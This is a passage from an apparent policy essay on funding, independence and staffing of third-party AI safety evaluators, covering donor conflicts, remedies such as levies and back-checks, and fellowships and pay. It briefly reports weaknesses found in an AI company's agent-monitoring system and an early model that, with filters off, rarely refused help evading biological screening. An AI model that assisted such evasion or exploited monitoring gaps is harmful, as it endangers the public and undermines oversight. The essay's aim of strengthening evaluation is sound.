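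Some money from investors in Anthropic reaches evaluators through foundations. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large investment round lists Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz among the others. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and donors recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, of which Tallinn is a major backer. Moskovitz is a main funder of Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The 2021 announcement doesn't show what these investors own now, and none of these records shows that anyone changed a finding.

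The link could become stronger. Stan reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If Berger is right, future evaluation budgets could depend on the share prices of the companies under evaluation. Moving shares into a charity would not remove the conflict, because the charity would have more to give away when the price rose.

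It is less clear which findings such a donor would want. An investor might prefer a report that a model is safe to release, but a report that it can do a week of expert work also makes the company look valuable. Some of these donors support evaluation because they fear advanced AI, and they could reward alarming warnings instead. The donors are therefore not neutral, even though their overall bias is hard to predict.

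Evaluators can cite rules on conflicts of interest and independence. Under METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if a conflict were fully disclosed. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It bars developers from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts. But evaluators wrote this standard for their own independence. The Forum was founded and is chaired by Transluce, itself an evaluator, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

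Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in AEF-1. On the checklist, evaluators state whether any staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether any recently left such a company, used to consult for one or have a job offer from one. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the preceding four years. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. If Anthropic still owns shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them, but AEF-1 would not prevent the assessment. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum should close these gaps, which would be easy to do.

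Evaluators' best evidence of their independence is what they have published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, no redacted information mattered to its conclusions.

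Evaluators fully captured by the companies would be unlikely to publish unfavourable findings. But such findings are weaker evidence against a subtler bias, because readers cannot see the criticism an evaluator softened or the questions it decided not to ask. Comparing assessments of the same model by evaluators with different funders would be more informative. If METR and a government institute independently reached similar conclusions, METR's donors would matter less to anyone relying on the result.

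Evaluators also have few other sources of money. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Without philanthropy, most nonprofit evaluators would probably have to charge developers, which would make the conflict of interest more direct. This is a good reason to keep accepting donations for now, while building an alternative before much more AI wealth reaches philanthropy.

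### What each remedy cuts off

Funders and governments have several ways to make evaluators more independent. Each deals with some kinds of influence and leaves others.

| Remedy | What it cuts off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | One company's control over an evaluator's income | Access, jobs and pressure from the industry as a whole |
| Random assignment | The reward for being known as lenient | Access, jobs and donors |
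| Government payment | Company fees and private donors | Political pressure, and access where the law doesn't require it |
| Back-checks | Much of the gain from shading a result | A question that was too narrow from the start |
| Donor disclosure | Secrecy | The donor's interest |
| Guaranteed access | The threat of exclusion | Fees, jobs and donors |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. If five developers contribute equally, an angry developer can withdraw only a fifth of the money. But the Forum is the developers' industry body, so an independent board would have to choose the evaluators. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that companies hold no board seats and that no single funder be indispensable to an evaluator.

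If contributions were voluntary, developers could still threaten to withdraw together. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already works this way, recovering nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses but choosing the inspectors itself. Companies must also not be able to choose who collects the levy. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide switched to a federal supervisor that had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised, and within a year Countrywide had nearly collapsed.

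Random assignment works best when there are many qualified evaluators, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Assigning a new team every few months would also waste the knowledge that an embedded team builds up about a company's systems. A regulator could instead leave the embedded team in place and randomly choose a second team to check its work.

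The checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. A team that audits 15 factories, with a 20% chance of a check each time, has only about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁵) of never being checked. At the same rate, an evaluator that writes four major reports a year would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of going unchecked that year. This strengthens the case for an independent rerun of every evaluation that clears a model for release. The second team should also choose some of its own questions, to catch what the first one left out.

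Donor disclosure costs little, and an evaluator could publish its large donors' known holdings in AI companies alongside each report. But disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The advisers were students in a laboratory, so the effect may be weaker among professionals with reputations to protect. Still, a funder should combine disclosure with other remedies rather than rely on it alone.

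Access is the hardest to protect because only the developer can grant it. A contract could guarantee access for two years and let the developer end it early only if an arbitrator found a serious breach, such as a leak of company secrets. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts also called for legal protections. A law could go further by requiring developers to give access to any accredited evaluator that the regulator assigns.

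*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Gujarat's audits were also mandatory, but before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Laws that require AI audits but let developers choose and pay the auditors could easily produce unreliable information too.

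## Training, fellowships and pay

Mandatory audits would also need people able to do them, and evaluators already struggle to hire. METR has about 35 staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise enough money to grow many times over but could not find the people, according to the Chinese news site 金融界 in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

The size of a field depends on how many people join and how many leave. If *E* people join each year and a share *q* of those already there leave, the number eventually settles at

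N = E / q

If 20 people join the field each year and 20% of its members leave, it settles at 100 people. Halving the share who leave or doubling the number who join would each raise that to 200, but halving the share who leave would also make the average evaluator more experienced.

### What evaluators earn

METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a job advert from March, lists a salary of $285,548 to $503,116. An earlier METR advert offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000, so the bottom of the range has risen by 81% and the top by 38%.

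METR's *Careers* page describes these base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. An older notice from METR (2026) compared its pay with local technology jobs "excluding equity". Shares probably account for most of the remaining gap in pay, because a nonprofit has none to offer. If an AI company offered the same salary plus $400,000 a year in shares, matching the shares in cash for 35 people would cost METR $14 million a year, about a fifth of the $71 million that donors committed to it over six months in 2026.

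Higher pay might persuade some people to stay. But METR has trouble hiring even at $503,000, which suggests that few people have the skills it wants. If every evaluator raised its pay, much of the extra money would go to people who already work in the field.

### What a few years of training can do

The best evidence on training comes from the Vietnam War, when young American doctors could fulfil their military service by working at the NIH for two or three years under leading biomedical researchers. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 doctors who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. The NIH admitted 1,929 and turned down 1,146.

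Those who trained at the NIH were twice as likely to take a research-focused job afterwards, and less likely to give up research for purely clinical work. They also published more, won more grants and mentored more people who became successful researchers. Many continued to move between patients and the laboratory for the rest of their careers, as was the practice at the NIH.

The NIH did not choose trainees at random, so its interviewers may have picked the people most likely to succeed in research anyway. Azoulay and colleagues compared doctors with similar records to reduce this problem. According to *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), oral histories suggest that the final decision depended more on how the interview happened to go than on signs of research talent.

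This study is most relevant to fellowships and secondments, and to core funding for the institutions that host them. The effect would probably be smaller in AI evaluation. The war sent the NIH able people who had little research experience and a strong reason to apply, whereas an evaluation fellowship mostly attracts people who already want to enter the field. The researchers did not test why the training worked, but they suspect that the skills and the network both mattered. If so, a fellow would learn more by working in a team that runs tests than by working alone on a grant.

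### Fellowships and secondments

Current fellowships are much shorter. MATS, one of the best known in AI safety, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for a few months. AI companies run fellowships too, and an Anthropic fellow led the work on a test of research judgement.

Such programmes can easily overestimate their effect by counting the former fellows who work in the field. Suppose a funder pays for 100 fellowships at $50,000 each, and two years later 60 of the fellows work in evaluation. That looks like $83,000 per evaluator. But if 45 out of 100 equally good rejected applicants also found evaluation jobs, the programme added only 15 people:

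$5,000,000 ÷ (60 − 45) = $333,000 each

A fellowship could learn its real effect from a partial lottery among applicants near the cutoff.

Secondments suit people who already have careers. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, usually for up to two years. A microbiologist could help a government institute design biology tests without giving up her permanent job. The institute could show her secret information about threats, which a nonprofit usually can't. She would leave when the secondment ended, but she might then teach students what she had learned, as the NIH's doctors did. Secondments from AI companies would create a conflict of interest.

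Funders can also try to recruit founders. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. This could give experienced people a reason to enter the field, but each new organisation will compete with METR and the government institutes for staff unless it trains its own.

### Early awards and the people who just miss them

Early awards can shape careers even when they don't improve research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants just above and just below the funding line for a €250,000 Dutch award to scientists who had recently finished a doctorate.

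| | Just above the line | Just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a midcareer grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, applicants who narrowly won the award had received about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it, not counting the award itself, but the award had no detectable effect on their publications or citations.

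Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied. Of the narrow losers who applied for the midcareer grant, 25% won it (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 ÷ 59). If the winners who applied had succeeded at the losers' rate, 15% of all narrow winners would have won the grant. By this rough calculation, applying more often explains about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. The earlier award may also have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

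*Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports a broader test covering more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries. Early winners did better everywhere, largely because they applied more often, with favouritism by reviewers playing a smaller part. RoRI's researchers also doubt that early rejection makes scientists stronger. Narrow losers who reapplied had more citations than narrow winners, but the researchers think this is most likely because losers reapply mainly when their research is going well.

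These studies are relevant to early-career grants and, to a lesser extent, recognition prizes. A young field with few awards could lose good people over nearly meaningless differences in score. A funder can tell applicants who narrowly miss out how close they came, at no cost, and offer some of them a small bridge grant until the next round.

### When private money replaces public money

Governments can also drive people out of research by cutting funding for whole fields. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, examined about 18,000 people who worked on grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared those in narrow fields where federal funding temporarily fell by at least 40% with those in fields that had no such cut.

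After a cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29% in fields that attract it, but their total funding fell by 14%. They published about 15% less, and most of the lost papers were more basic and more cited. Their chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, although the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. They also became about 30% less likely to work at a university.

The fall in publications is the least certain of these results, because the yearly estimates are noisy. The rise in patents is harder to explain by a lack of money alone. Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies want to own what they pay for. Over 40% of the patents held by private firms belonged to a firm that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. Contracts between companies and universities give the sponsor broad rights over the results, whereas federal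 grants generally leave researchers free to publish or use them.

The study is therefore relevant to choosing between government grants and research contracts with companies. Evaluators seldom need patents, but a developer that pays for a test may want to own the tasks or keep the results confidential. Foundations rarely make such demands, so replacing government money with a foundation's should harm openness less than replacing it with a developer's.

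Researchers with recent awards were unaffected, presumably because they didn't need new money yet. A funder could therefore stagger its grants so that evaluation teams don't all come up for renewal in the same bad year.

Deeper cuts can reduce the supply of people for decades. US military funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that universities then employed fewer scientists and trained fewer PhDs. Early-career scientists with military funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, many of them for industry. In the most affected areas of defence technology, patents that drew on science increased at first, then went into a long decline. Fewer PhDs went to work for defence companies.

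The cuts to military research are the closest evidence on doctoral funding. They suggest that if a government left the training of evaluators to AI companies, it might notice no problem for several years, while the companies hired people trained on earlier grants. The comparison is loose, because military research was far larger than AI evaluation has ever been, and the cuts affected equipment and senior posts as well as students.

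### The skills that are missing

Dangerous capability evaluation needs specialists in measurement theory as well as machine learning researchers. Machine learning researchers can build a cyber range, but few have learned how to check whether its scores measure the intended skill. People who design school examinations study this problem. Given 200 virology questions, a specialist in measurement theory would look for questions that strong virologists get wrong and weaker virologists get right.

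Uplift studies need people who can design experiments. Suppose a trial puts 76 novices in each group, and 10% of those without AI finish a laboratory task. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the AI model's effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 27%. If the model doubled the rate to 20%, the trial would probably miss the effect. A statistician would work this out before recruitment and might suggest giving partial credit, which usually makes smaller effects detectable.

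Biosecurity specialists have to be available at short notice. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Four days is too short a time to recruit and train testers, so they must already have been on someone's payroll.

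In cybersecurity, evaluators need people who have broken into networks or investigated break-ins. METR has advertised for such a specialist (*Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*) to support its work inside AI companies. Specialists like this can choose from many other employers.

### What would draw them in

A tenured statistician has little reason to leave for a two-year grant, but might accept a joint post. At a salary of $200,000, two days a week of their time would cost $80,000 a year before overheads. A funder could hire six such professors for slightly less than one METR researcher at the top of the pay range. Part-time professors couldn't run urgent tests, but they could design the sampling, check the analysis and supervise doctoral students.

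Academics also need to publish, so confidential test results are of little use to them. A funder could guarantee their right to publish new statistical methods, using retired tasks as examples.

Access to unreleased models should attract researchers who want to study systems that nobody else can, but the working conditions are often poor. Testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they sometimes get days instead of weeks with a model. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A company that gives good access to a team without a statistician may get only a larger number of doubtful results.

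Small changes to hiring can help too. METR's older notice gave one to four weeks as the ideal trial period, which would put off many people with jobs. Its careers page now describes a paid trial of about two days. As a nonprofit, METR can also sponsor foreign specialists for a US work visa without entering the lottery that most companies face.

Job security may matter most to people with established careers. The Hughes institute keeps paying people for two years after their appointments end. This would be a good model for security specialists, because their skills go out of date if they spend too long on an unproductive project.

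### When AI writes the tests

AI agents can now write many test tasks, so evaluators need fewer people for that job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists creating datasets as something AI can already do. But someone still has to check the tasks. If an agent drafts 400 overnight and a specialist spends half an hour on each, the checking takes 200 hours, or five working weeks.

Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Owen and Bye asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison covered only one technique, so models might do much better or worse on others.

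*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study led by an Anthropic fellow, tests judgement more directly. Experienced researchers rated AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were strongly confident. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

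Experienced researchers would disagree with the answer key almost a quarter of the time, even on pairs of proposals chosen for confident labels. An AI model wrote the proposals, so the result might not hold for proposals written by people. Still, it would be unwise to let a model decide which evaluation projects to fund.

Automation therefore makes judgement more valuable, but could also make it harder to acquire. New evaluators have usually learned by writing tasks and watching them fail. If AI agents write the tasks, fellows will need another way to practise. A fellowship could give fellows AI-written tasks in which an expert has planted faults, and compare the faults they find with the expert's list.

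It is harder to say how much a funder should invest in doctorates. A student who starts in 2027 might finish in 2032, and by then models may judge research better than people do. Short conversion courses for statisticians and security specialists would produce evaluators sooner. Funding a doctorate is still reasonable if the student works on real evaluations from the first year, because the funder then gets useful research even if the job the student trained for no longer exists.
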